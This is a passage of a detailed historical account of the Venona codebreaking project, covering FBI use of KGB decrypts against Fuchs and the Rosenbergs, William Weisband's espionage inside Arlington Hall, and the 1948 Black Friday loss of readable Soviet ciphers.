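On 19 October 1948 Reynolds brought Robert Lamphere, an FBI counterintelligence supervisor, to a meeting at Arlington Hall. Lamphere had worked on German and Soviet cases in New York during the war. He and Gardner met privately the next day and stayed in constant touch for six years.

Gardner usually handed over a translation once it was about 60 per cent complete and sent improved versions later. Lamphere looked for anything the FBI could check against records or witnesses, such as a journey, a job, a college or a document title. He ran the investigations from headquarters and sent Gardner the findings. He and Reynolds supplied 14 reports in 1948, and Lamphere sent 40 in 1949 and 77 in 1950.

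These reports helped with the codebook as well as the suspects. If the FBI established that an agent had worked for a particular company or visited a particular city, Gardner could test whether the name fitted a gap in his text. Rowlett had already asked for Bentley's grand jury testimony, because outside material on the same subject might help to recover "code text and code book values". Early in 1947 the analysts knew the meanings of about 320 groups in the KGB's codebook. By April 1949 they knew 4,144, and they eventually recovered more than 8,400 of its 10,000 groups.

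The first important result of the partnership came in November 1948, when the FBI identified ROBERT as Silvermaster and PILOT as Ludwig Ullman, who lived in Silvermaster's house. DORA was Silvermaster's wife, Helen. Ullman had been an Army Air Forces officer at the Pentagon, which explained how the KGB got the War Department papers. Bentley had named this group to the FBI three years earlier but had brought no documents. The decrypted KGB messages, written before she defected, supported her account. The government never charged any of the three with espionage.

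### From REST to Klaus Fuchs

To find the spies in the atomic bomb project, the codebreakers first had to discover what the KGB called it. Gardner had several times come across ENORMOZ, a Russian spelling of "enormous", without any useful context. In April 1948 he reported on a New York message from 16 December 1944, in which a passage about a man connected with ENORMOZ was followed, after ten unreadable groups, by "OPPENHEIM" and "KISTIAKOWSKI". The subject could have changed in the gap, but Gardner doubted it. Robert Oppenheimer had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, and George Kistiakowsky had been in charge of its explosives division.

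An agent with the cover name REST, later CHARLES, appears in several of the ENORMOZ messages. Benson gives the text of one from 15 June 1944, in which the New York office told Moscow that it had received from REST the third part of a report numbered MSN-12, whose title translates as "Efferent Fluctuation in a Stream". The office described the diffusion method, a way of separating uranium isotopes, as his speciality. REST said that the British ("ISLANDERS") and the Americans ("TOWNSMEN") had fallen out over delays in this research, and he doubted he could stay in the United States (the "COUNTRY") without arousing suspicion.

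The agent was a scientist who worked on diffusion and could obtain a particular numbered report. He was probably a member of the British mission, since he expected to have trouble staying in America. Few people could fit this description. On 13 August 1949 Howse pointed the messages out to GCHQ and noted that at least one of the spies in them appeared to be British.

In his memoir, *The FBI-KGB War*, Lamphere recalled asking the Atomic Energy Commission about the report and learning that its author was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had come over with the British mission. A colleague could have passed on a copy, but other messages referred to the agent's sister in the United States, and Fuchs had a sister in Massachusetts. Kirby's briefing notes date the identification to 25 August 1949 and attribute it to messages sent between 15 June and 14 November 1944, most of which the codebreakers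 had read in 1948 and 1949.

One earlier message would have made the search much easier. On 9 February 1944 the New York office described REST's first meeting with his courier and mentioned that REST had arrived in September with the British mission. The codebreakers had probably not read it yet. It falls outside the dates in Kirby's notes, and the KGB sent it before the change of indicator that made matches easier to find.

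By 1949 Fuchs held a senior post at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre. British investigators began questioning him in December, and he confessed in January 1950. His admissions and the decrypts led the FBI to Harry Gold, the courier mentioned in the February message, who confessed in May. Gold led the FBI to David Greenglass, who had worked at Los Alamos as an Army technician.

### ANTENNA, LIBERAL and Julius Rosenberg

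Gardner had been writing about Greenglass's brother-in-law since 1947 without knowing who he was. Gardner's first report mentioned an agent called LIBERAL, whose cover name had been ANTENNA until September 1944. LIBERAL had a wife called Ethel, who was 29 and had been married for about five years. Her name had given Gardner some trouble because the clerk had used a single code group for "the", spelling it E-THE-L. In April 1948 Gardner wrote that he knew so much about LIBERAL, his wife and his friends that "it would seem possible to identify him".

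Identifying ANTENNA took two more years, and an incomplete translation may have caused some of the delay. Gardner had partly read a message from 5 May 1944 that seemed to describe ANTENNA as a 25-year-old who had taken a course at Cooper Union, an engineering college in New York, and had lost a job at an Army Signal Corps laboratory because of union activity. In the complete text, the New York office was asking to recruit Alfred Sarant, whom ANTENNA had suggested, and the biography was Sarant's. ANTENNA was Julius Rosenberg, an engineer who had studied at City College. At the end of 1949, Kirby's notes still listed Joel Barr, another engineer in Rosenberg's network, as a possible ANTENNA.

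Gardner and Kirby both recalled that Army intelligence identified ANTENNA as Rosenberg well before the FBI did. Kirby remembered writing Rosenberg's name on a slip of paper and giving it to Gardner, who dated this to before October 1948. Lamphere did not believe it, but NSA sides with Gardner and Kirby. Army papers in the file with Gardner's reports suggest that the Army was at least looking in the right place. They concern Max Elitcher, an old school friend whom ANTENNA visited in Washington in 1944 and whose real name the KGB used in its message. But nobody has found the slip of paper, and it is hard to see why Kirby would have kept Barr in his notes if he already knew the answer. The first documented identification is the FBI's in 1950.

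On 23 June 1950 Lamphere sent Gardner a 46-page study of all the KGB cover names. He listed 64 that the FBI had identified, some only tentatively, and 206 that it had not. The 64 included 34 Americans who seemed to be working for the KGB, as well as Soviet officials and American public figures who were not under suspicion. Lamphere thought that ALES might be the former State Department official Alger Hiss. Historians still dispute this. Kirby's notes from late 1949 had mentioned another agent, an aircraft engineer named Jones York. His case soon led the FBI to Weisband, who worked at Arlington Hall.

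In Lamphere's study, ANTENNA and LIBERAL were still among the 206 unidentified names. Four days later he added a page identifying both as probably Julius Rosenberg. FBI agents had already questioned Rosenberg on 16 June, after Greenglass named him. Benson writes that the FBI had identified the Rosenbergs from the decrypts before this, but Lamphere's list suggests otherwise. The decrypts led to Fuchs, and through him to Greenglass, but the FBI seems to have identified Rosenberg from a confession. The FBI arrested Julius Rosenberg on 17 July and his wife Ethel on 11 August.

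Many of the other cover names on the list were never identified. According to Bill Kulp, one of the last heads of the Venona unit, most of the unidentified American cover names appear in three messages or fewer, which gave the FBI very little to check.

### Why the decrypts stayed out of court

The prosecutors could not show a jury the decrypts, because a trial would have revealed to Moscow which messages the Americans could read and how. Weisband and Philby had already told Moscow about the work, but the prosecutors did not know that. In a 1956 memorandum, the FBI official Alan Belmont also raised legal objections. A judge might exclude the messages as hearsay, since neither the officers who sent them nor those who received them would testify. The prosecution would have to rely on codebreakers to explain the text, and the defence could demand that its own experts examine their work.

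Such experts would have found plenty to question. In September 1948 Colonel Harold Hayes, then head of Arlington Hall, told the Navy that the Army could not "vouch for the absolute reliability" of the translations, because each depended on only two messages that shared a page of key. Gardner's reports also contained errors that a defence lawyer could use. Rosenberg's lawyers could have shown the jury an official translation that gave ANTENNA another man's age and education.

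The FBI therefore used the decrypts to decide whom to investigate and then looked for other evidence. This worked well when a suspect confessed, as Fuchs and Gold did, but Judith Coplon did not confess. She was an analyst at the Justice Department, where she saw FBI reports on suspected foreign agents. On 21 February 1949 the FBI identified her as SIMA from KGB messages sent between July 1944 and January 1945. The Bureau tapped her telephones, followed her and planted a false memorandum for her to steal. On 4 March agents arrested her in Manhattan with Valentin Gubitchev, a Soviet employee of the United Nations. She had the memorandum and notes from FBI files in her handbag.

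Juries in Washington and New York convicted Judith Coplon. In December 1950 an appeals court overturned the New York verdict because agents had arrested her without a warrant and the government had not shown that its evidence was independent of the wiretaps, although Judge Learned Hand wrote that her guilt was plain. FBI witnesses would say only that their first lead had come from a confidential informant, because they could not mention the telegrams that were the real source. Wiretaps on her calls to her lawyer also put the Washington conviction in doubt. The government never retried her and dropped the charges in 1967. A decrypt could have shown that the investigation had not begun with a wiretap, but it would not have made the arrest lawful.

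Greenglass, his wife Ruth, Gold and Elitcher testified for the prosecution at the Rosenbergs' trial in March 1951. The jury convicted both Rosenbergs of conspiracy to commit espionage, and the government executed them on 19 June 1953. The decrypts leave little doubt about Julius's guilt. They show him recruiting engineers, handling cameras and film, and running a group of at least eight agents. They contain much less about Ethel. In September 1944 the New York office reported that she and Julius had recommended Ruth Greenglass to the KGB. On 27 November it described Ethel as devoted and aware of her husband's work, but said that because of her delicate health she "does not work". This might have meant only that she had no outside job, which was true at the time, but Gardner suggested in August 1948 that "work" meant secret work.

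Benson concludes that the best evidence against Ethel Rosenberg was trial testimony, not the telegrams. That testimony is now somewhat less convincing, because Greenglass told the jury that his sister typed up his notes on the bomb but admitted to the journalist Sam Roberts half a century later that he did not remember her doing so. At the trial, neither the jurors nor her lawyers could compare his story with the KGB's own description of her.

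Theodore Hall, a young physicist at Los Alamos, benefited from the same policy. The KGB had used his real name in a telegram before it started calling him MLAD ("young"), so the FBI identified him easily. Agents questioned him in 1951, but he admitted nothing and they had no witness against him. He was never charged, and he later moved to Cambridge, England, where he worked as a biophysicist.

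## 1941 to 1950: William Weisband inside Arlington Hall

William Weisband had been a KGB agent for about ten years when he joined the Soviet section at Arlington Hall, probably in January 1945. He kept his job until May 1950, when the FBI investigated him for something he had done in Los Angeles early in the war. While he was alive, American investigators had almost no direct evidence that he had given Moscow anything from Arlington Hall. Direct evidence came in the 1990s, from notes on KGB files.

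For Benson's 1995 history, Benson and Phillips reconstructed the case mainly from scattered personnel records and interviews with former colleagues. Benson and Schindler could also draw on the KGB notes and newly released FBI files for their 2003 NSA symposium paper, *The Greatest Intelligence Disaster in U.S. History*. They are much surer of several points than Benson was in 1995, not always with good reason.

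### A courier in New York

Weisband told the Army that he was born in Alexandria, Egypt, in 1908 to a Russian father and a Romanian mother. Benson and Schindler write that this was a lie and that he was born in Russia. Gonzalez (2020), in *William Weisband*, thinks he was probably born in Odessa. Records differ on whether he reached the United States in 1925 or 1929. He became a citizen in 1938. Besides English, he spoke Russian, French, Italian, Arabic, Spanish and German, though not all of them well.

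A KGB plan of March 1949 for running agents in Washington lists Weisband as an agent since 1934. Alexander Vassiliev, a former KGB officer, copied the entry from the KGB's archive into one of his notebooks, now the Wilson Center's *Black Notebook*. Two former KGB agents also told the FBI that they remembered him from the mid-1930s.

It is less clear how the KGB recruited him. Gonzalez thinks it happened in Moscow, where she believes he attended the Lenin School, which trained foreign Communists. But according to the employment history that Benson pieced together, he worked at the Waldorf-Astoria hotel in New York from 1931 to 1936, which leaves little time for a long stay in Moscow. That history is probably based on forms Weisband filled in himself, and Benson and Schindler suspect that gaps in his record conceal training in the Soviet Union. One of his agents later remembered him saying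 that he had travelled to Kazakhstan and other outlying parts of the country for "them".

Weisband seems to have been a courier in New York. A former girlfriend, who had met him in a dance hall in late 1937 or early 1938, told the FBI that he was well paid to collect and deliver packages on a fixed schedule, sometimes meeting people he had never met before. She would wait in a car or at her apartment until he came back. He told her that "they" would kill him if they found out he had confided in her.

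On 1 November 1938 the New York police arrested Weisband for harbouring an illegal immigrant known as John Frank Pollock. Benson and Schindler report that the two men had rented an apartment together and stopped paying for it, although they seemed to have plenty of cash, so their landlady called the police. The case against Weisband apparently went no further. Pollock disappeared after his release. The FBI came to believe he was a KGB "illegal", an agent living abroad under a false identity without diplomatic cover, but never found him.

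### York and the torn photograph

In the summer of 1941 Weisband moved to Los Angeles, where he became the handler of Jones Orin York, an engineer in the aircraft industry. York had joined Northrop in 1935 and met a group of visiting Soviet officials at the factory that year. They took him to dinner and got him drunk. One of them, an aviation specialist and KGB officer called Stanislav Shumovsky, asked him for aircraft data and paid him a little for it. York then worked for two other handlers, whom he knew as "Brooks" and "Werner".

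In 1941 Werner told York to expect someone new. He tore a photograph of the child film star Shirley Temple in two and gave York one half. One evening in August or September, a man came to York's apartment in Hollywood with the other half. He said his name was Bill, and York remembered the surname as something like "Vilesband".

York said he could go on supplying information but needed a camera, so Weisband gave him about $250 at their second meeting. York spent $257 on a Contax on 15 October. Nine years later, the purchase helped the FBI work out when the two men had met. York at first thought it was in 1940, but he was sure he had met Bill a month or two before he bought the camera, and agents found the dated record of the sale.

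Over the next year the two men met at bars and nightclubs around Hollywood. Weisband brought lists of what Moscow wanted, such as aircraft specifications and details of radar and armaments. York photographed documents, including the specifications of the P-61 Black Widow fighter, or gave Weisband summaries. Weisband took notes in Arabic in newspaper margins. He complained that the Western Allies were doing nothing while "our people are dying by the thousands", by which he meant the Russians. Benson puts Weisband's total payments to York at about $1,500.

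The Army drafted Weisband on 1 September 1942, and his meetings with York ended around then. York went on spying for other handlers, one of whom eventually led the FBI to both of them.

### How he got into the Soviet section

Weisband trained as a Signal Corps officer and first went to Arlington Hall in June 1943, for a course of about a month. Arthur Levenson, a classmate who had already worked there, was surprised to hear that the Army was sending Weisband, partly because Weisband was foreign-born. Levenson, who later became a senior NSA official, said in 1980 that "they should have listened to me".

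After a few weeks in London, Weisband spent a year with the Army's signals intelligence unit in the Mediterranean, mainly as a liaison officer with the Free French. One of his commanding officers remembered his work as excellent. He also got to know Colonel Harold Hayes, who ran the Army's codebreaking in that theatre until February 1944 and then headed operations at Arlington Hall. When Frank Rowlett told Hayes he needed a Russian linguist, Hayes sent for Weisband, who arrived in October.

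Rowlett recalled that Weisband came without the usual check by the Counter Intelligence Corps, the Army's security investigators. Rowlett told Hayes this was irregular, but Hayes vouched for Weisband and Rowlett did not object further.

This was certainly lax, but a check might not have stopped him. The Army had already cleared him for cryptographic work in April 1943, and he almost certainly needed some kind of approval to take the course at Arlington Hall. Its rules called for citizens, "preferably native born", which did not exclude him. Gene Grabeel had also started work, on the Soviet cables, before anyone finished checking her background. When the Army did investigate Weisband's background, between August 1949 and March 1950, it interviewed Rowlett and two of Weisband's friends and found nothing against him. A more determined inquiry might have found the 1938 arrest, but the arrest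 would not have shown who Pollock was.

Weisband may not have gone straight to the Soviet section. Maurice Klein, an assistant to Rowlett who became Weisband's closest friend at Arlington Hall, remembered Hayes asking him to find Weisband a job, preferably in the French unit. Lowell Derbyshire, who ran the work on Romance languages, told the FBI that Weisband worked with him in late 1944 and moved to the Soviet section early in 1945.

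Someone who had worked closely with William Smith, the head of that section, told Benson repeatedly that Smith had not wanted Weisband there. In another version, Ferdinand Coudert also objected to Weisband's foreign connections. But Coudert denied this and said that, as far as he knew, Smith had not objected either. He remembered Weisband as "no intellectual" but pleasant company, with Russian good enough to correct Coudert's grammar.

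### The floorwalker

Weisband's official posts were modest. By June 1946, now a civilian, he was assistant director of the Soviet section's language staff, and in 1947 he also belonged to a unit working on Soviet military and air force messages. But for two or three years he was the section's best Russian linguist, and his job included helping anyone who had trouble with the language. Grabeel called him a "floorwalker", after the men who patrolled department stores, and said he did "absolutely nothing". Meredith Gardner thought he was a busybody. They did not become suspicious because he had a reason to be almost anywhere.

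Weisband seems to have chosen his company carefully. He spent a lot of time with Ruby Roland Caporaletti, the secretary who typed nearly all the section's reports. She told Benson and Phillips that he would stand behind her and read as she typed, and asked her to show him anything interesting that reached her desk. He gave a party for the section chiefs and their secretaries, although he was junior to most of the guests. Hayes, who became head of the agency, seems to have remained a friend.

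Weisband also sold rings, bracelets and watches at work, carrying them in a chamois bag. His family had been in the jewellery business, and his colleagues assumed the stock came from his late brother. Selling jewellery gave him an excuse to visit New York every few weeks and may have helped explain his spending. Benson and Schindler report that several colleagues noticed his gambling and drinking, but nobody asked how he could afford to be so generous.

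He also had several chances to learn how the codebreakers worked. In 1947 Ray VanHouten, who led the section's cryptanalysts, gave regular briefings to senior officials on which Soviet systems were readable and which might be soon. He used charts and actual pairs of messages enciphered with the same key. Afterwards, while these were still on display, Weisband would press him to explain how the analysts had solved the messages. VanHouten did not think Weisband was quick to understand.

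If so, a training exercise should have helped. Grabeel and a colleague wanted better teaching material for new analysts than live traffic, so they enciphered two code texts with the same key and had the trainees separate them. Weisband helped the newcomers solve the exercise. He could have explained to Moscow, without any mathematics, that the codebreakers were finding pairs of messages that shared a page of key.

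Early in 1948 a new employee on Rowlett's staff prepared a monthly report, intended only for Hayes, on progress against every foreign cipher. Weisband asked her for a copy. She said she had no authority to give him one, and he replied that he had always seen it before. This was true. The colleague who usually prepared the report had let him read it because he did not have enough to do.

Benson found no evidence that anyone caught Weisband removing papers, but Arlington Hall did not watch its documents closely. He could easily have taken some home at night, photographed them and returned them in the morning.

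### Looking over Gardner's shoulder

Gardner told Benson that Weisband stood behind him in December 1946 while he filled in the worksheet for message 1699, which listed atomic scientists. The message was one of the first decrypts to show espionage.

Some books about the case describe a similar scene, but with Kim Philby standing behind Gardner. Philby cannot have been there on that occasion because he did not arrive in Washington until October 1949. Benson traces the confusion to the MI5 officer Peter Wright, who probably misunderstood something he had heard. Gardner denied that Philby had ever watched him at his desk, but wrote in 1955 that Philby had attended some conferences over the worksheets in Carter Clarke's office. This may have made the mistaken version easier to believe.

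Gardner's orders not to tell colleagues such as McDonald what the messages said were a form of compartmentation, which means restricting each employee to the parts of a secret programme that the job requires. At Arlington Hall, compartmentation limited what people could tell one another but did little to limit where they could walk or whose desk they could stand beside. Weisband was not in the small group working on the KGB cables, but he saw the most sensitive result as Gardner wrote it down.

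The agency tightened these arrangements only around the end of 1948, when officials had begun to suspect a spy. Benson judged that Weisband had access to the entire Soviet programme until then. Oliver Kirby, who ran the Soviet section by that time, recalled that Colonel Lester Forney of Army intelligence had recruited people at Arlington Hall to report on their colleagues. Two of them doubted Weisband's loyalty and suitability, and somebody then limited his access in particular, probably in 1949.

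Weisband still had information to report despite both measures. By June 1948 he was deputy head of a unit that scanned unenciphered Soviet messages, and by December the unit had about 55 people.

### Was ZVENO Weisband?

Weisband had been out of touch with York since 1942, so his colleagues' memories show what he could have told the KGB but not whether he was still working for it. Three KGB cables in Arlington Hall's own files may provide part of the answer. They mention an agent with the cover name ZVENO, Russian for "link". The analysts did not issue their best translation of the earliest cable until 1979, twelve years after Weisband's death, and nobody connected him with it until Benson and Phillips did their research.

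The New York office sent that cable on 26 June 1943. (The 2003 paper dates it to 23 June.) It fits Weisband's Army records closely:

| ZVENO, in the cable | Weisband |
|---|---|
| Had spent four weeks at a school in "…INGTON, VIRGINIA", learning Italian | Attended a course at Arlington Hall from 3 June to 6 July; it had German, Japanese and Italian branches |
| Expected to leave the United States in the first half of July | Left on 17 July |
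| Expected to reach Britain at the end of July | Arrived on 29 July |
| Would hear the password "Hullo, Bill. Greetings from Grigorij" | Was known to York as Bill; Grigory Kheifits headed the KGB office in San Francisco |
| Had to mention the West Coast in his reply | Had handled York in Los Angeles |

The language course is the weak point in identifying ZVENO as Weisband. His surviving records do not show which branch he attended. Benson inferred that it was Italian because the German course took seven weeks and the Japanese eighteen. He also wondered whether the OSS or another agency had taught Italian somewhere in Arlington, in which case ZVENO could have been somebody else. The CIA had once guessed that ZVENO belonged to the OSS. Benson therefore rated the identification as "possibly William W. Weisband", the weakest of the three grades that Venona's analysts used for a named suspect.

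In the second cable, from 30 August 1944, the New York office told Moscow that it had heard news of ZVENO from ZVENO's brother, through the wife of an agent called VOLUNTEER. The news is unreadable. Weisband did have a brother in New York with Communist connections, and Weisband was about to come home from Italy, but in 1995 Benson did not know who VOLUNTEER was.

Benson and Schindler identify VOLUNTEER's wife as Lona Cohen, whom a British court convicted of espionage in 1961. She had been a nanny for the jeweller Harry Winston's family while Weisband's brother Mark was a salesman for Winston's firm. This is the best new evidence in their paper, because it connects the Cohens and the Weisbands without relying on Army postings or language courses.

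Benson and Schindler give more weight to the third cable, although it is mostly unreadable and their interpretation depends on one man's memory. On 16 February 1945 Moscow told the New York office, apparently on information from Soviet naval intelligence, that ZVENO would be waiting for a meeting on 24 February at nine in the evening. In 1995 Benson could not see why the navy would be involved. A CIA official who had known Weisband later offered a possible explanation. Weisband had told him that he once interpreted for a high-level Soviet naval delegation in the Mediterranean. Benson and Schindler conclude that the naval officers reactivated Weisband as an agent and then handed him back to the KGB.

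The identification now looks very strong, though not quite as settled as they present it. The Wilson Center's *Index and Concordance to Alexander Vassiliev's Notebooks and Soviet Cables* (2014) gives "Link" as Weisband's KGB cover name until 1945, followed by "Zhora" and, from 1950, "Vasin". However, it lists Weisband only as the "likely" identity of ZVENO in the cables.

### Contact, a gap and contact again

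The meeting of 24 February 1945 may well have taken place. In his memoirs, the KGB officer Aleksandr Feklisov described a meeting in New York that month with an American Army officer from Arlington Hall, whom he called RUPERT. Benson and Schindler think RUPERT was Weisband, disguised with details from another agent. They write that Weisband regularly passed information to the KGB from then on.

The KGB's plan of March 1949 contradicts the second part of this. In the entry that Vassiliev copied, Weisband was inactive from 1945 until February 1948. The defections of Gouzenko and Bentley in the autumn of 1945 had frightened Moscow into suspending its intelligence work in the United States that November and December, and according to the *Black Notebook* it did not resume until September 1947. This was probably why Weisband was inactive, rather than anything he had done. Any contact that began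 in February 1945 therefore lasted ten months at most.

In those months Weisband could have reported that Arlington Hall had found reused key pages in the KGB's messages. Benson is sure that Weisband's new colleagues would have briefed him on the discovery, but no record shows that he reported it. For the next two years he probably had nobody to tell. Yuri Modin, a KGB officer who worked with the British spies, later confirmed that Weisband had passed on what he saw at Gardner's desk. But unless the KGB's dates are wrong, that news took more than a year to reach Moscow.

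After February 1948 Weisband quickly began supplying documents to Yuri Bruslov, a KGB officer at the Soviet embassy who appears in the files as "Pavel". At first he handed them over at meetings, and according to the plan, he supplied a large quantity of very valuable material within a year. From August 1948 he left documents in hiding places instead, and the two men met only every six to eight weeks to discuss instructions.

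Weisband was getting nervous. Benson and Schindler report that in July 1948 he asked Moscow not to change its ciphers so fast, in case the changes gave him away. He asked for Soviet asylum that year, but Moscow did not agree until April 1950. By March 1949 the KGB had decided to make him inactive again because Washington had become too dangerous. The plan provided for occasional meetings at a restaurant outside the city, the last on 16 April 1950. Benson and Schindler date the final meeting to 10 April and say that he received almost $1,700. That same day, FBI agents in Los Angeles were interviewing York.

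### From Sabatini to York to Weisband

The FBI had reached York through the cables. In the autumn of 1943, its agents had seen Amadeo Sabatini, a former miner and Spanish Civil War veteran, with Kheifits of the KGB's San Francisco office. In 1949 the FBI found Sabatini in the decrypts under the cover name NIK and questioned him. He admitted that he had handled York, whom investigators had by then identified as IGLA ("needle"). According to an October 1943 cable from San Francisco, IGLA had delivered five rolls of film about a new aircraft and badly needed money for a house.

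None of these cables mentioned Weisband. The agents got his name from York, who told them about the torn photograph and the man called Bill. York recognized Weisband in a picture and later picked him out of a crowd outside a federal building.

The FBI had a photograph to show York because it already knew about Weisband. In 1948 it had learned that he was in touch with a suspected Communist Party official in California, and it told Army intelligence in September 1949. It may not have known at first where he worked. The Bureau treated the matter as one of loyalty, not espionage, and the Army's favourable background investigation came soon afterwards. The authorities therefore had at least two warnings before York talked, the FBI's report and the doubts of Forney's two informants, but neither exposed Weisband.

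On 12 April 1950 Wesley Reynolds, the FBI's liaison officer, told Clarke, now head of the Army Security Agency, that Weisband was apparently a Soviet spy. Weisband had left that agency in 1949 for the Armed Forces Security Agency (AFSA), in the same buildings. Clarke and an AFSA admiral told Reynolds they had feared a leak because the Soviets kept changing ciphers just after the codebreakers broke into them. Rowlett agreed that Weisband could have been the source of serious leaks.

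FBI agents first interviewed Weisband on 9 May. He denied spying, taking classified papers out of Arlington Hall or knowing any Communists, but he would not sign a sworn statement saying so. He admitted losing $25,000 of his inheritance by gambling. AFSA suspended him on 12 May, a month after Reynolds's visit. It also suspended his wife, Mabel, who worked for the agency and knew nothing about his spying. She soon resigned.

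### Contempt of court

That summer Weisband appeared before a federal grand jury in Los Angeles that was investigating Communist activity and Soviet espionage. He did not return when the jury told him to. He was arrested for contempt, convicted in November, and spent a year in a federal prison camp on McNeil Island, Washington.

The two main accounts give different dates for Weisband's grand jury appearance and conviction. Benson's history gives 12 August and 1 November, while the 2003 paper gives 12 July and 21 November. July is more plausible for the appearance. The jury had told Weisband to return in a week, so if he had first appeared on 12 August, he would not yet have been due back on 16 August, when Benson and Schindler date his arrest.

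The government never charged Weisband with espionage, partly because the evidence was limited. York could testify about aircraft documents in 1941 and 1942, but the FBI had no witness to anything later, and Weisband admitted nothing. His former employers also did not want a trial. Even the existence of the codebreaking programme was secret, and to explain what he had betrayed, prosecutors would have had to discuss in public which Soviet ciphers the Americans had been reading.

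Kirby assessed the damage at the time, and he and his superiors concluded that it was very great. But Weisband no longer had access, and they preferred to move on. Kirby told Benson that AFSA was quite happy for Weisband to say nothing and go to jail for contempt. Its director, Admiral Earl Stone, had worried that Weisband might talk to the grand jury.

This reluctance also limited the investigation. The FBI questioned senior men such as Rowlett, Hayes and Derbyshire, but never interviewed Gardner, Phillips, Grabeel, Coudert or Caporaletti, who could have described how Weisband moved around the section and what he had asked to see. The agents working on Weisband evidently did not know about Venona, and nobody told Lamphere, the FBI's main expert on Venona, that a Soviet agent had watched the work begin. Lamphere told Benson that he had no personal knowledge of the case.

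The codebreakers' security staff also knew little about the case. Reynolds, who had brought Clarke the news in 1950, later became the NSA's director of security. When he and a colleague visited the CIA in July 1960, they did not know the details York had given the FBI ten years earlier. Benson blames the reorganizations that had replaced one agency with another, and thinks AFSA "papered over" the case too quickly.

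Weisband settled in northern Virginia, near Arlington Hall, and sold insurance. In 1953 he identified York from a photograph but refused to discuss him. Weisband may have tried to return to the KGB. Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB officer who defected in December 1961, told the FBI that in the summer of 1952 he had come across an argument at headquarters about who should handle a former agent who had been in touch with the New York office. The agent had worked in an American "ciphering or deciphering" service, had served a short jail term around 1950 and had some connection with Alexandria. Benson wondered if the description fit Weisband too perfectly, although Golitsyn gave it before he was likely to have seen any American files.

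In March 1966 the FBI told the NSA that it had no objection to an approach to Weisband, but nothing seems to have come of it. He died of a heart attack on 14 May 1967. According to Benson and Schindler, the deputy head of the KGB's Washington office drove to Weisband's home that month with a bag of cash to reward his past services. Nobody answered the door. The officer tried again a couple of days later and learned that Weisband had died the week before.

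## 1948 to 1952: the loss of current Soviet traffic and its causes

Gardner's group was a small part of the American effort against Soviet ciphers. In August 1948 it had seven members, and he was the only real Russian linguist among them. Far more people were trying to read the current messages of the Soviet armed forces, police and industry. During 1948 Moscow changed its ciphers and made this current traffic unreadable, though it could do nothing about the wartime cables already in American files. The codebreakers came to call the loss Black Friday.

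### BOURBON

The American and British attack on postwar Soviet communications began in August 1945 under the code name BOURBON. Until June 1946 only selected staff knew about it because, according to Peterson's *Before BOURBON*, the Soviet Union was an ally, and allies should not have been listening to each other. Analysts soon used the name for anything Soviet. NSA's *The Days of BOURBON* gives the example of attacking the "BOURBON navy". The Americans officially dropped the name in December 1947 in favor of "Russian problem", but historians still use it for the work of 1948.

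American work on Soviet codes produced little at first. In mid-1946, French messages supplied half of the finished reports from the Army codebreakers at Arlington Hall, according to the National Security Archive's *National Security Agency Releases History of Cold War Intelligence Activities* (2008), a research institute's commentary on declassified histories. By October, they and their Navy counterparts were putting their greatest effort into Soviet military, air and naval systems, and NSA reports that the breaks came quite quickly.

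BOURBON grew while the United States and Britain were cutting their armed forces. NSA's *Beyond BOURBON* (1995), an internal history of the work in 1948, counts 675 Americans processing Soviet traffic in Washington in December 1947 and 1,073 a year later. By then they made up about a third of the staff at the two codebreaking centres. Colonel Harold Hayes, the head of Arlington Hall, estimated in 1948 that up to 70 per cent of the raw Soviet traffic still came from British sources.

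Hatch and Benson (2000) write in *The Korean War* that Arlington Hall could read enciphered messages from the Soviet military, the police and industrial bodies, and was using them to assemble "a remarkably complete picture" of Soviet national security. They compare this favourably with the successes of the Second World War. In *The Greatest Intelligence Disaster in U.S. History*, Benson and Schindler call it a "second ULTRA", after the wartime name for intelligence from German ciphers, and count five top secret systems.

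These claims are hard to check because NSA has released very little about the systems or what the messages contained. It removed nearly all of the chapter on cryptanalysis from *Beyond BOURBON* but left some of the headings, which show that the codebreakers named two of the systems Coleridge and Longfellow. A system called Albatross replaced Coleridge, and the codebreakers could no longer read Longfellow.

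### Which Friday?

Hatch and Benson write that every readable Soviet system "went dark" in rapid succession during 1948. American cryptanalysts called these losses "Black Friday", although they took several months and probably none happened on a Friday. Benson and Schindler also describe a gradual loss, which they say began in the middle of the year.

Other accounts describe a sudden change in late October. The essay *Inkblots and Bullet Holes* dates it to Friday, 29 October 1948, and describes a "massive, synchronized overhaul" of Soviet ciphers and radio procedures. The National Security Archive says that Army intelligence discovered an across-the-board change in October. In a CrimeReads extract from his book *Betrayal in Berlin*, Steve Vogel writes that the changes started almost overnight in late October.

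The Soviet changes had clearly begun before the supposed Black Friday. Weisband asked the KGB in July to slow them down. In August a Soviet order directed that enciphered messages should go by landline as far as possible, which put them out of reach of radio interception. On 26 October, three days before Black Friday, the US Navy's codebreakers circulated a study of these events. Its title, which Benson gives as "The Pattern of Soviet Conduct in Connection with Service Cryptography and Communications", shows that the changes were already under way, since there could be no pattern to study before the first one.

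There may still have been a large loss at the end of October. On 15 November Edward Travis, the head of GCHQ, wrote to Hayes about the sudden disappearance of high-grade Soviet traffic, and the board that supervised American codebreaking discussed the problem the next day. The evidence fits a series of losses starting around the middle of 1948, possibly with a particularly bad one in the autumn.

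A third date, 20 December 1949, belongs to a different story about diplomatic traffic. In this version, the codebreakers read Soviet diplomatic messages until that day, when Moscow changed the system, probably because of espionage, and they lost it for ever. Benson treats this as a legend that people told elsewhere in NSA but not in the Venona unit. NSA withheld his explanation of the date when it released his history. (It was a Tuesday.)

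The legend is certainly wrong about Venona. Venona depended on duplicated key pages, and the Soviet missions had used up nearly all of them by 1949, so there was little current traffic left to lose. The older messages remained on file, and work on them was speeding up. One collection of Gardner's New York translations, which runs to mid-1952, contains 291 items, all but one dated after 1 July 1949. The collection exaggerates the increase, because his earlier results had mostly gone into reports, but it clearly shows that he kept translating after Black Friday.

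### Leak or better security?

The Americans and the British suspected a spy almost immediately, but they could not agree on whether there was one. In November 1948 the British sent the American board four possible explanations for the loss of traffic: the Soviets were preparing for war, methodically improving their security, temporarily taking systems off the air to fix defects, or reacting to a leak. The British had ruled out preparations for war but could not choose among the other three.

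Hayes told the board that he was "strongly inclined toward the belief" that a leak was the main cause. He was right to worry about a leak. Hayes himself had brought Weisband to Arlington Hall and vouched for him. Captain Joseph Wenger, who ran the Navy's codebreaking, thought a Soviet security programme was the most likely cause but did not rule out a leak.

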